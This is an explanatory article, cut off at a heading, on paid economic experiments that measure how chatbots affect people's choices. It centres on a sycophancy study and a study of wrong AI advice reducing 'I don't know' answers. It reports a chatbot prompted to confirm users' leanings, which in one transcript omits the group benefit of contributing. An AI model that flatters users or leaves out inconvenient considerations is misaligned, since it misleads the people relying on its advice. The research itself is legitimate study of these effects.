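# Incentivized economic experiments as a way to measure how AI affects people

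## What paid experiments are and what they are compared with

A paid experiment, or incentivized experiment, is a study in which participants' choices change how much money they or other people receive. Economists developed the method to study markets, bargaining and generosity. Researchers now also use it to measure how AI systems affect their users. They compare the choices participants make with and without a chatbot's help, or with versions of the chatbot that differ in a single trait.

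In March 2026, two economists at Carnegie Mellon University ran an experiment of this kind, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In one task, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger, whom the software picks at random from the other participants. She keeps the rest. The researchers double whatever she sends, but there is a 10% chance that the doubled sum disappears and neither person gets it. Each dollar she sends is therefore worth $1.80 to the stranger on average. Economists call this a dictator game because the recipient has no say in the outcome.

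Before deciding, she reports whether she is leaning towards sending little or nothing, or towards sending a substantial amount. She may then discuss the choice with a chatbot for between two and a half and four minutes, after which she sets a slider to a final amount. The session contains ten such tasks on different subjects. At the end, the researchers draw one at random and carry out her decision, so if they draw the giving task, they transfer the amount she chose.

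### Isolating the effect of the chatbot

When people are randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so any difference in their choices that is too large to be luck is an effect of the chat. Comparing people who chose to consult a chatbot with people who did not would reveal little about that effect, because the two groups may also differ in caution, confidence or generosity.

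The comparison also needs a control group, here participants who face the same decision without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann used two chatbots. One had a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message) that imitated an ordinary consumer product. The other had the same prompt plus a sentence telling it to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. That sentence was meant to raise the model's sycophancy, its tendency to support, agree with or flatter users because of what they already think. Changing one characteristic and randomly assigning people to the versions is a trait manipulation. It needs a manipulation check, which measures whether the trait changed and by how much. Comparing the two chatbots isolates the effect of the added sycophancy, while comparing each with the control group shows whether it changes what people would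 have done alone. A study without a control group might find that a flattering chatbot leads to worse choices than a blunt one, but it couldn't show whether both are better than no chatbot.

In a between-person design, each participant experiences one condition, while in a within-person design, each experiences several. Conlon and Schwardmann used a within-person design in which everyone did three tasks without AI, three with the ordinary chatbot, three with the more sycophantic one, and a tenth in a randomly chosen condition, all in random order. Because each person appears in every condition, stable differences between people, such as how generous they are, cancel out, and a smaller sample can detect a given effect. The drawback is carry-over between conditions. Someone who has just used a flattering chatbot may find the ordinary one cold by comparison, and someone who sees several versions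 is more likely to guess what the study is about. An experiment can also combine the two designs. In this one, nobody did the giving task twice, so the results for that task alone still compare different people.

Researchers express effects in standard deviation (SD) units so that they can compare results measured in dollars, percentages and hours. They divide each effect by the standard deviation of choices in the control group, which measures how much those choices vary. If gifts in the control group had a standard deviation of $1, a chat that raised the average gift by 20 cents would have an effect of 0.2 SD. The size of an effect in SD units doesn't show how important it is, because a shift of a few cents can look large when nearly everyone in the control group chooses the same amount.

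An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a chatbot encourages people to do whatever they were already inclined to do, generous people may give more while others keep more, and the mean gift can stay the same. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore track the polarization of choices, the gap in final choices between people who first leaned one way and people who first leaned the other.

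With thirty tasks and several possible outcomes, some comparison will look striking by chance. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to pick out that comparison afterwards. Before collecting data, they file a public plan that specifies details such as the main outcomes and the grounds for excluding participants. Conlon and Schwardmann filed such a plan. They also took their tasks from a collection that Benjamin Enke and colleagues had assembled in 2025 for other purposes, which kept them from selecting tasks likely to produce a particular answer.

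### Why the money has to depend on the choice

The reasoning behind the payments comes from Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for work on laboratory experiments. Smith wanted to test theories of markets, but people value goods differently and an experimenter cannot observe those values. His solution, in *Experimental economics* (1976), was to set the values himself. The experimenter hands out a token that is worthless in itself and promises one buyer $5 for it. If that buyer gets the token for $3, they earn $2, and if they pay $6, they lose $1. The promise induces a value of $5, which the experimenter knows exactly.

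*Foundations of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2002) sets out the general version. A participant can buy any quantity *q* at a price *p*, and she is paid *R*(*q*) − *pq*, where *R* is a reward schedule that the experimenter writes. Her satisfaction from that money is *u*(*R*(*q*) − *pq*), but the experimenter doesn't know the function *u*. Her best quantity satisfies *u*′ × (*R*′(*q*) − *p*) = 0. As long as more money is better than less, *u*′ is positive, so the condition reduces to *R*′(*q*) = *p* whatever the shape of *u*. She should therefore keep buying until the reward for one more unit equals its price. For example, if the marginal reward is 10 − *q* dollars and the price is $4, she should buy six units.

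Three conditions must hold for this to work. Participants must want the payment. The payment must depend on their choices in a way they understand (saliency), so a flat fee for showing up does not qualify, as Healy (2026) points out in *ExpEcon Methods*. And it must be large enough to outweigh other influences on the choice, such as boredom or the effort of working out the answer (dominance). The first condition is in Smith's 1976 paper. According to Cox and Sadiraj (2018), in *Incentives*, the terms saliency and dominance come from Louis Wilde in 1981, and Smith adopted them the following year. Participants must also believe they will be paid as promised, which is one reason experimental economists bar deceiving them.

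Dominance is the hardest of the three to achieve. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, conceded that, apart from their pay, people may like or dislike making a decision, its result and what others earn from it. In market experiments, Smith paid buyers and sellers a commission of 5 cents per trade so that the effort of trading would not deter them. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly paid an extra 25 cents to participants whose chats ranked in the top half for being engaged and on topic. Their stakes were still modest. A $3 task with roughly a one-in-ten chance of counting is worth about 30 cents in expectation, and a tired participant might well give that up to finish sooner.

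Paying for one task drawn at random saves money and also helps keep early earnings from affecting later decisions. If every task paid out, someone who had done well early on could become careless or generous later. With a single draw, each decision might be the only one that counts, so participants do best by treating it that way. A payment rule is called incentive-compatible if people do best under it by choosing or answering truthfully. The random draw is incentive-compatible provided that people weigh each decision separately, which standard theory assumes but real people may not always do. Cox and Sadiraj complain that many experiments with several decisions use payment rules that are not incentive-compatible.

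An alternative to paying participants is to ask them to imagine the money. Smith accepted that telling participants to act as if profits were real can be informative, but expected the results to depend more than paid results would on who runs the experiment, who takes part and how complicated the task is. The evidence on whether payment changes behaviour is mixed. Even Conlon and Schwardmann left six of their thirty tasks hypothetical, including a question about how much the government should spend on curing a disease.

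### Tasks with a correct answer and tasks without one

Another of the thirty tasks concerns two bags of marbles. In the Red Bag, 60% of the marbles are red, and in the Blue Bag, 40% are red. The Blue Bag was twice as likely to be selected as the Red Bag. A marble drawn from the selected bag is red. How likely is it that the marble came from the Red Bag?

The chance that a red marble came from the Red Bag is about 43%. In thirty repetitions, the Red Bag would on average come up ten times and yield six red marbles, and the Blue Bag would come up twenty times and yield eight, so six of the fourteen red marbles would come from the Red Bag. Participants earn $3 if their answer is within 5 percentage points of the correct figure. A better answer is one closer to 43%, so a chatbot does measurable harm if it encourages someone's hunch that a red marble must have come from the Red Bag.

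The giving task has no such figure. Sending nothing maximizes the sender's own earnings, while sending everything maximizes the expected total for the two people, since $3 becomes $5.40 on average. The right choice depends on how much the sender cares about the stranger, which the task is designed to reveal. In Smith's market experiments, participants usually saw only their own payoffs so that concern for others would not interfere. The dictator game is used to study that concern. Cox and Sadiraj explain that the recipient cannot respond, so there are no tactical reasons for giving, and the game has therefore become a favourite tool for measuring how people weigh the interests of others. The payment determines how much it costs participants to act on a value they already have, rather than inducing a value as it did in Smith's experiments.

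If a chat moves someone from sending $1 to sending $2, the researchers know that her decision changed and that the stranger gained. They need a further standard to call the change an improvement. That standard could be factual, if she had overlooked the 10% risk and the chatbot pointed it out, or moral, if one holds that people ought to give more. It could also be her own judgment. Conlon and Schwardmann ask participants how certain they are that the best amount, given their preferences, lies within 10 cents of the one they chose. This measure relies on the participant's own values, but it has a weakness in studies of sycophancy, because flattery could make her more certain without improving her decision.

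### The four alternatives

Most of what researchers know about the behaviour of chatbots comes from cheaper methods, several of which also appear inside paid experiments.

A self-report is what participants say about their own attitudes, feelings, intentions or past behaviour, when their pay doesn't depend on the answer. It adds only one question to a survey, and researchers can use it to measure things they can't measure with any payment rule, such as whether someone feels lonely or plans to apologize to a friend. However, they can't tell from the answer whether the person would act on it, or how much politeness or a wish to seem consistent shaped it.

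Ratings are scores that people give to an AI's answer or to a whole conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate each chat for usefulness and enjoyment on scales from 1 to 5. Ratings are quick to gather in large numbers and capture what users like, but users can give a high score to advice that left them worse off. The same experiment also asked for a preference that could have real consequences. Participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, knowing that one such choice would take effect for 1% of them.

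Researchers can also replace human participants with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the human side of a conversation or experiment. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists standing in for human subjects among the early uses of language models in economics. Such simulations need only computing time, and they can include conversations too harmful to try on real people. However, a simulated user has no real money at stake, even if it is told that it has $3, and only data from people can show whether it reacts as a person would.

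The fourth method, the model-only test, scores what a model writes and involves no human participants. To see whether their chatbots were typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and scored the replies. Anyone with access to the models can repeat these 3,240 exchanges, whereas the experiment itself needed 1,510 people, half of whom took an hour or more. But no participants read the replies, so the scores can't show what a reader would have done next.

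### What a model writes and what people do

The difference between these methods matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because a model's behaviour and its effect on people are different things. Developers can adjust the behaviour directly, and model-only tests measure it well, but much of the concern about sycophancy is about the effect on people.

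A model's score on a test of its replies can differ from its effect on people in either direction. A model may score badly without changing what anyone does. Users may discount its praise, as buyers discount an advertisement, or its flattering reply may also contain a fact they had missed. The opposite case is harder to notice. A chatbot could discuss the giving task neutrally, without agreeing or flattering, and mention the risk of loss but never the doubling. It would pass a test for sycophancy, and participants might still send much less than they would have sent alone.

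Telling these cases apart requires both measurements on the same conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore kept the transcripts, counted the considerations the chatbot raised for and against the participant's leaning, and compared those counts with the amounts on the sliders.

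## Whether paying people changes what they do with AI advice

Researchers who pay for one of ten $3 tasks, chosen at random, usually describe the stakes of each task as $3, although its expected payment is 30 cents. That description is fair only if participants reason about the random draw in a particular way.

### Making a choice count

Each of a participant's ten decisions has a 1/10 chance of being drawn to take effect. The draw therefore multiplies the value she places on every option in a task by 0.1, and her choice in that task does not change what the other nine are worth to her. If she would rather keep the whole $3 than give $1 away when the decision is certain to count, she should still prefer that under the draw. This assumes that she understands the draw, trusts the researchers to honour it and judges each decision by itself. Someone who treats the ten decisions as a bundle, for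 instance by gambling in one task because she played safe in another, may choose differently than she would in a single task.

Effort is different because she makes it whether or not the draw picks the task. If another minute of thought raises her chance of earning $3 by 20 percentage points, that minute is worth 60 cents when the task is certain to count and 6 cents under the draw. Random payment can therefore preserve people's preferences among options they already understand while weakening their reason to think harder.

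There is little evidence on the effects of random payment. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned. In one of them, Jane Beattie and Graham Loomes offered people gambles that were hypothetical, had a one-in-four chance of being real or were certain to be real. The payment method made no difference on three of the four questions. On the fourth, 36% of people took the riskier option when the gamble was hypothetical, 22% when it had a chance of being real and 8% when it was certain to be real, so random payment had only part of the effect of certain payment. Camerer and Hogarth judged random and certain payment roughly equivalent for simple choices but wanted more careful tests.

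Some experiments carry out participants' choices with a much smaller probability. Before each decision except the last, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather discuss the current task or a later one with a chatbot. They carried out one such choice for a random 1% of participants. Giving everyone the chats they asked for would have undone the random assignment to conditions. The 1% rule keeps that assignment intact for nearly everyone and still gives the choice a possible consequence, but participants have little reason to deliberate.

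For questions with a correct answer, researchers can pay a fixed bonus, as in the marble task, and add a penalty to discourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents and "I don't know" leaves pay unchanged. Someone who believes she is right with probability *p* expects to gain 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents by answering. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should answer when she is more than 50% sure and otherwise say "I don't know".

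### Paying for beliefs and prices

To find out how likely someone thinks an event is, economists often use the binarized scoring rule. A participant reports a probability *q* that a hidden urn is red, and her report determines her chance of winning a prize. That chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn turns out to be red and 1 − *q*² if it turns out to be blue. If her true belief is *p*, her overall chance of winning is

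1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Since she can only win or miss a single prize, her attitude to risk should not matter.

The formula also shows how little a false report costs. Someone who believes that red has an 80% chance but reports 70% lowers her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, an average loss of 8 cents on an $8 prize. But her chance of winning if the urn is blue rises from 36% to 51%, which may appeal to someone who wants protection against the less likely result.

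Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people tell the truth under this rule. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that the urn was red and then asked them to report it. All the students were told that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. One group could also see the exact chance of winning for each possible report, and 41.5% of its reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that couldn't. When the stated chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the students who saw the figures tended to err towards 50%. Another group learned the figures gradually from feedback, and its false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

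A rule can be incentive-compatible in theory and still distort answers. In a review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the incentives in the most popular rules for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports. In an AI experiment, this distortion could hide an effect. If a chatbot raised someone's confidence from 60% to 90%, and the payment rule pulled both reports towards 50%, the measured change would be too small. Danz and colleagues found such a distortion when they repeated a known study of gender and competition. Men were more confident than women when participants did not see the detailed incentives, but the difference disappeared when participants saw them. A safer procedure is to tell participants that accuracy pays best and offer the formula on request. Only one of the 60 students in the group without the figures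 asked for the formula.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method elicits prices, such as the most someone would pay to use a chatbot. A participant names that price, a computer draws a price at random, and she buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than hers. Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays. If access is worth $2 to her, bidding $3 could make her buy at $2.50, and bidding $1 could make her miss a chance to buy at $1.50. Small errors cost little here as well. If every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely, overbidding by $1 costs her 5 cents on average. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by Julie Irwin and colleagues that raised the cost of a $1 error from 1 cent to 20 cents. The average bid did not change significantly, but the standard deviation of the bids halved.

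### What money changed in earlier experiments

The most common result in Camerer and Hogarth's review was that payment made no difference to average performance. They did not sample studies systematically, so their counts are only a rough guide. Introducing a small payment for performance changed behaviour more often than increasing a small payment did.

Payment helped most when people could do better by trying harder. In a memory experiment, participants who earned money for each correct item recalled 12.0 items from a list of 28, compared with 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When they only had to recognize items they had seen, payment barely helped (16.3 versus 15.8).

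Payment can also make people worse at using advice. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked participants to predict which students had won honours and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Participants who weren't paid for performance mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned money for each correct prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63% right. The difference is small, but it shows that following advice less often is not necessarily an improvement.

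Most researchers have lacked the money to test whether people would reason better if much more depended on it. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues got around this by recruiting 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of another kind for a possible bonus. The researchers picked one of the second pair at random and paid the bonus if the answer was correct. The bonus was $1.30 in some sessions and $130 in others, and the larger sum exceeded the median student's monthly income. The researchers displayed the amount prominently and ran the experiment at a laboratory that forbids deception. Two-thirds of participants later recalled the amount exactly.

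With the larger bonus, students spent 39% longer on each question, but their accuracy did not improve significantly in five of the six tasks. In one of those five, students estimated the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, given how common the disease is and how often the test errs. About 11% of answers to questions of this type were roughly correct with the small bonus and 8% with the large one. The exception was a pair of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, where accuracy rose from 38% to about 48%. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5.

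Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people overcome a wrong first impulse but doesn't help if they don't know how to solve the problem. A panel of 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics had expected the money to help more, predicting that performance would improve by about 25% between the small and large bonuses.

Ordinary laboratory pay had even less effect on effort. Students spent about as long on each question with the $1.30 bonus as with no bonus, but this comparison was not randomized because the unpaid questions always came first. At Kenyan prices, $1.30 was worth as much as $23.50 in the United States, so the expected 30 cents in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks probably did not make people reason much harder.

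### Wrong AI advice with money at stake

The most direct evidence on payment and AI advice is in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Because following good advice is often sensible, using wrong advice made it easier to tell overreliance from reasonable delegation.

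In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could press a button to consult the model. The tool failed on about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with replies they had recorded in advance, and the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added payments for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". The rest neither earned nor lost money on their answers. In Study 2, the payment rule was explained once, and participants reported how confident they were after each question. Study 3 dropped the confidence question and repeated the payment rule with every film question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

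| Share of the six questions | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know", Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

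Access to AI made people answer more questions and get fewer right. It also made them much more confident. Average confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when there were no stakes, and 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it when there were.

The low scores suggest that many participants copied the advice. Of the 18 recorded replies, one matched the researchers' answer key (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white football kit with blue trim). Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored between about 6% and 11%, depending on how the graders scored the kit. The AI groups without stakes scored between 7% and 11%.

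Financial stakes reduced reliance on AI advice. Participants with stakes requested advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.44 for those without, and on 4.53 compared with 5.27 in Study 3. Stakes also improved accuracy among people with AI in all three studies. In Studies 3 and 4, they raised accuracy only in that group, which narrowed the accuracy gap between people with and without AI from 17 to 11 percentage points in Study 3 and from 20 to 13 in Study 4. These accuracy analyses were exploratory, but the pattern appeared in two separate samples.

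The results for "I don't know" answers were different. Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the predictions that stakes would make people decline to answer more often and that AI would weaken this effect. In Study 3, stakes did raise the rate of declining, but by similar amounts with AI (6 points) and without it (9 points), so the gap between the two groups stayed at 30 points or more. AI did not significantly change the effect of stakes on declining in any of the three studies.

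The payments probably did not do more because they reward people for acting on their beliefs, and many participants believed the advice. Under the 10-cent rule, someone who is 73.5% sure expects to gain 4.7 cents by answering, so declining to answer looks like a mistake to her. But the answers were mostly wrong. At the average rates in Study 3, participants with AI and stakes would have lost 36 cents over the six questions, while those without AI would have lost about 3 cents. The penalty could deter people who already doubted the advice, but it gave everyone else no new reason to doubt it.

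The sums were also small, and the researchers do not know whether larger ones would close more of the gap. They also could not tell whether people declined less often because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made it easier to commit to one, or because fluent wording made them feel less uncertain. They point to earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate and more confident, and payment did not eliminate the pattern either.

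The findings come from one kind of question and from advice that was almost always wrong. With a more reliable model, declining to answer less often could be the right response, and paying people could do harm if it led them to override good answers, as it did with the honours formula. In Study 2, people without AI or stakes declined only 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the other studies. The researchers suspect that asking people to rate their confidence in Study 2 encouraged them to guess.

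### Where payment should matter most and least

Payment should matter a great deal in studies of generosity, because giving away imaginary money costs nothing. In a dictator game that Camerer and Hogarth include in their review, people gave away 48% of a hypothetical sum on average. With about $5 of real money they gave 28%, and with about $10 they gave 23%. An experiment with imaginary money would therefore overstate how much people give, and could misjudge how much a chatbot changes it. People also overstate what they would buy. When researchers offered people a juicer, chocolates or a calculator, 31% said they would buy, but only 9% did when they had to pay. People also tend to take fewer risks when gambles are real.

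Payment should also affect how hard people try when a task is dull or when attention improves performance, such as checking a chatbot's answer against a document. Whether people admit ignorance depends as much on how the payment is designed as on its size. If correct answers earn a bonus and errors carry no penalty, people lose nothing by guessing, so "I don't know" needs to pay more than a wrong answer. Even then, the payment will mostly help people who have some doubt.

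Payment should matter least for problems that people don't know how to solve. A larger bonus probably won't help someone who doesn't know how to work out the probability in the marble task, but a chatbot could explain the method. Payment also seems to matter little in some bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, so an ungenerous proposal is already risky. Camerer and Hogarth count six studies of this game in which higher stakes had no effect on average behaviour, and a seventh in which people were less likely to reject a given percentage when the stakes were higher.

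Camerer and Hogarth recommend that researchers run the same task with different levels of payment where earlier findings conflict. That recommendation applies to AI advice because the evidence is still sparse. Researchers can follow it by using the design of Marcoccia and colleagues, who varied AI access and payment independently.

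## Experiments on AI advice before a paid decision

The experiments with film questions tested advice that was almost always wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann studied more ordinary advice, in which a chatbot may agree with the user and still mention something useful. They asked whether talking to a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour, and whether a more sycophantic chatbot has a larger effect.

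### The thirty decisions and how they paid

Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten tasks chosen at random from the thirty. Before saying which way they leaned, they read a description of the task and answered two comprehension questions. They made about a third of their 15,100 decisions without AI and the rest after chatting with either the ordinary chatbot, which Conlon and Schwardmann call the baseline, or the more sycophantic one.

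The software drafted the first message of each chat, which described the task and gave the participant's leaning. Participants could rewrite this message before sending it, but did so in only about 14% of chats. The chatbot had no other information about the task, so it often lacked the exact odds and payoffs unless the participant typed them in. The average chat lasted three minutes, in which the participant wrote about 80 words and the chatbot about 160. Half the chats used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and half its older GPT-4o.

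Twenty-four of the thirty tasks could affect someone's pay. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, participants earned $3 if their answer was close enough. In most of the others, the researchers carried out the participant's choice. Participants who offered to count the 1s in twenty tables of numbers had to count them, at 25 cents a table. Those who split an imaginary $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund would receive the value of their portfolio a year later, divided by 350. In another task, participants decided how much of a contest winner's $3 to give to the loser. To make that decision real, Conlon and Schwardmann surprised 7% of participants with an eleventh task, in which they competed in the contest.

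The other six tasks were hypothetical. Participants said:

- how much more per month they would pay to lease a hybrid car
- how much the government should spend on curing a disease
- how strongly they supported a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation
- what they would pay for two bags of coffee
- what $100 in the US stock market would be worth after three years
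- what sum today would be worth as much to them as $100 in six months

These six tasks were already unpaid in the collection they come from, *Behavioral Attenuation* by Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025). A typical participant thus made eight decisions that could pay and two that could not. Conlon and Schwardmann do not report separate results for paid and unpaid tasks, so their experiment doesn't show whether payment changed the effect of the advice. In the original collection, a tenfold increase in pay made no meaningful difference to how strongly people's choices responded to the facts of a task, but those participants had no AI to consult.

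### Measuring whether choices move together

Every task has an "up" and a "down" direction, and in the giving task up means sending more. Among people who decided without AI, those leaning up chose 1.028 SD higher on average than those leaning down. This gap is the polarization of choices, and the experiment measures how a chat changes it.

The calculation compares people who leaned the same way. Among those leaning up, choices were 0.113 SD lower after a chat with the baseline chatbot than without one. Among those leaning down, choices were 0.103 SD higher. The change in polarization is the first effect minus the second:

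−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 SD.

The negative result means that the chat brought the two groups closer together, which Conlon and Schwardmann call depolarization. In a task where choices had a standard deviation of $1, the gap between the groups would shrink by roughly a fifth, from about $1.03 to $0.81.

Participants stated which way they leaned before they knew whether they would chat with the AI, so the chat could not influence their answer. The answer had no consequences for them, but it predicted their behaviour well. In all thirty tasks, participants without AI who leaned up chose higher on average than those who leaned down.

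The measure doesn't show whether people chose better. In the marble task, someone leaning towards 70% and someone leaning towards 20% both improve if they move towards the correct answer of 43%, but the giving task has no correct answer.

The three tasks that offer only two options also create a technical weakness. Suppose that 95% of people who lean towards cooperating with a partner do cooperate when they decide alone. A chat that merely confused some of them could easily lower that figure but could hardly raise it, which would look like depolarization. Conlon and Schwardmann repeated the analysis, replacing the choice in these three tasks with participants' stated certainty that the "up" option was best. The overall effect shrank from −0.216 to −0.141 SD. That is still clearly below zero, but about a third of the original estimate depends on how one treats three of the thirty tasks.

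### What the two chatbots changed

The more sycophantic chatbot barely changed the gap between the groups. Its estimated effect was −0.033 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from no chat but clearly different from the baseline chatbot's −0.216 SD.

| Effect compared with no chat (SD) | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
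| Choices of people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Polarization of choices | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Polarization of choices, with certainty used in the two-option tasks | −0.141 | −0.008 |
| Polarization of confidence | −0.072 | +0.120 |
| Size of errors in tasks with a correct answer | −0.122 | −0.097 |
| Certainty in tasks with a correct answer | +0.155 | +0.170 |
| Certainty in other tasks | +0.127 | +0.196 |

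Making the same chatbot more sycophantic widened the gap between the groups by about 0.18 SD, nearly enough to cancel the effect of the baseline advice. The more sycophantic version still narrowed the gap somewhat with GPT-4o (−0.09 SD after adjusting for differences between people and tasks), but not with GPT-5.2 (+0.03 SD).

After most decisions, participants also said how sure they were that the right choice lay on one side of a threshold, such as above $1.50 in the giving task. The more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of the side they had first favoured. This widened the gap in confidence between people who had first favoured opposite sides by 0.12 SD, but their choices did not move apart. Researchers who had asked only about confidence would have concluded that the chatbot polarized people.

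Participants' certainty about their exact choice is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Certainty rose after a baseline chat, which Conlon and Schwardmann treat as a sign that participants found the advice informative and, in tasks with no correct answer, as evidence of better decisions. But in those tasks, the more sycophantic version raised certainty significantly more, even though its advice was more one-sided. Reassurance alone can evidently make people more certain, so the evidence on accuracy is more convincing than the evidence on certainty.

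In the seven tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 SD. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced them by 0.10 SD in the simple comparison, but by only 0.04 SD after adjusting for people and tasks. It is unclear whether the two chatbots differed in accuracy.

The baseline chatbot's depolarizing effect was −0.18 SD in the first five tasks and −0.24 SD in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every participant used both chatbots, so if the baseline one depolarized choices only because it seemed critical compared with the flattering one, its effect should have grown as participants gained experience with both.

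### Differences between tasks

The baseline chatbot brought choices closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was significant at the 10% level in ten of them. It moved choices significantly further apart in only one task, the price of coffee. If the chatbot had no effect in any task, about three of the 30 results would be significant by chance, split between the two directions. Ten in one direction is far more than chance would produce, but one in the other is about what we would expect. Coffee was also one of the hypothetical tasks, but a single case can't show whether that mattered.

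Conlon and Schwardmann preregistered several ways of dividing the tasks, and the effect did not differ significantly under any of them. It was −0.18 SD in tasks with a correct answer and −0.13 SD in tasks without one. It was −0.15 SD in complex tasks and −0.12 SD in simple ones.

The conclusion that depolarization occurs in both moral and non-moral tasks is less certain for moral tasks, such as giving and cooperating. The estimate for these tasks was −0.07 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.14, which is compatible with the −0.16 SD in non-moral tasks but also with no effect. Higher choices in moral tasks are usually more generous or cooperative, and the more sycophantic chatbot moved people who already leaned toward higher choices another 0.14 SD in that direction. This is one of many subgroup comparisons, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for later experiments than as a result.

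One task contained a mistake. Participants stated the smallest payment they would accept instead of having the researchers buy a carbon offset. Someone who values the offset highly should ask for a large payment, but the buttons for stating a leaning implied the reverse. The transcripts suggest that participants followed the buttons. Without this task, the overall effect is slightly larger, at −0.24 SD.

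### Why a sycophantic chatbot might bring choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann favour an explanation based on information. On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The baseline chatbot's other 38% went against that leaning and may have influenced the user more. Someone leaning towards a large gift has probably already thought of the reasons for generosity, so hearing them again changes little, while a reason to give less is more likely to be new to her.

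Two of the published transcripts illustrate the difference. In the task, three people each have $3 and can put any part of it into a fund, which grows by 20% before the group divides it equally. Both participants leaned towards contributing little. The baseline chatbot expressed sympathy with the first, but also pointed out that contributions benefit the group and suggested a moderate sum, and the participant put in $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot encouraged the second to rely on past experience of ungenerous people and never mentioned the gain to the group, and this participant put in nothing. The two participants may have differed to begin with, so the transcripts only show how the mechanism could work.

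The fall in errors is better evidence that the chatbot conveyed something useful. The effect on polarization also looked larger when participants had at first misunderstood the task (−0.36 SD) than when they had not (−0.19 SD), though that difference could be due to chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that more sycophancy left people's choices further apart. If sycophancy had backfired, with people noticing the flattery, distrusting it and reconsidering, more of it would have brought choices closer together. Across tasks, too, depolarization was about 0.11 SD weaker where the chatbot's considerations were 10 percentage points more one-sided. The balance of considerations predicted choices better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattering language predicted them least. These comparisons across tasks and between predictors are not randomized, because what a chatbot writes depends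 on the task and on what the user has typed.

Extra time to think is harder to rule out as an explanation. A chat delays the decision by about three minutes, and people might moderate their choices because they think longer. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that the content of the chats mattered and that depolarization was no stronger in tasks where people took longer. Chats with the two chatbots were also equally long, so time cannot explain why their effects differed. But extra thinking could have moderated choices in both conditions, and the added sycophancy could have offset that effect in one of them. The experiment had no control group that spent three minutes thinking alone, which would have separated the effect of the advice from that of the pause.

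Noise could also narrow the gap, because when people who would choose near the end of a scale become careless, their choices mostly move towards the middle. This may have contributed to the narrower gap in the two-option tasks. In most of the other tasks, people without AI chose far from the ends of the scale, so careless choices should have made errors larger, not smaller.

### What the experts predicted

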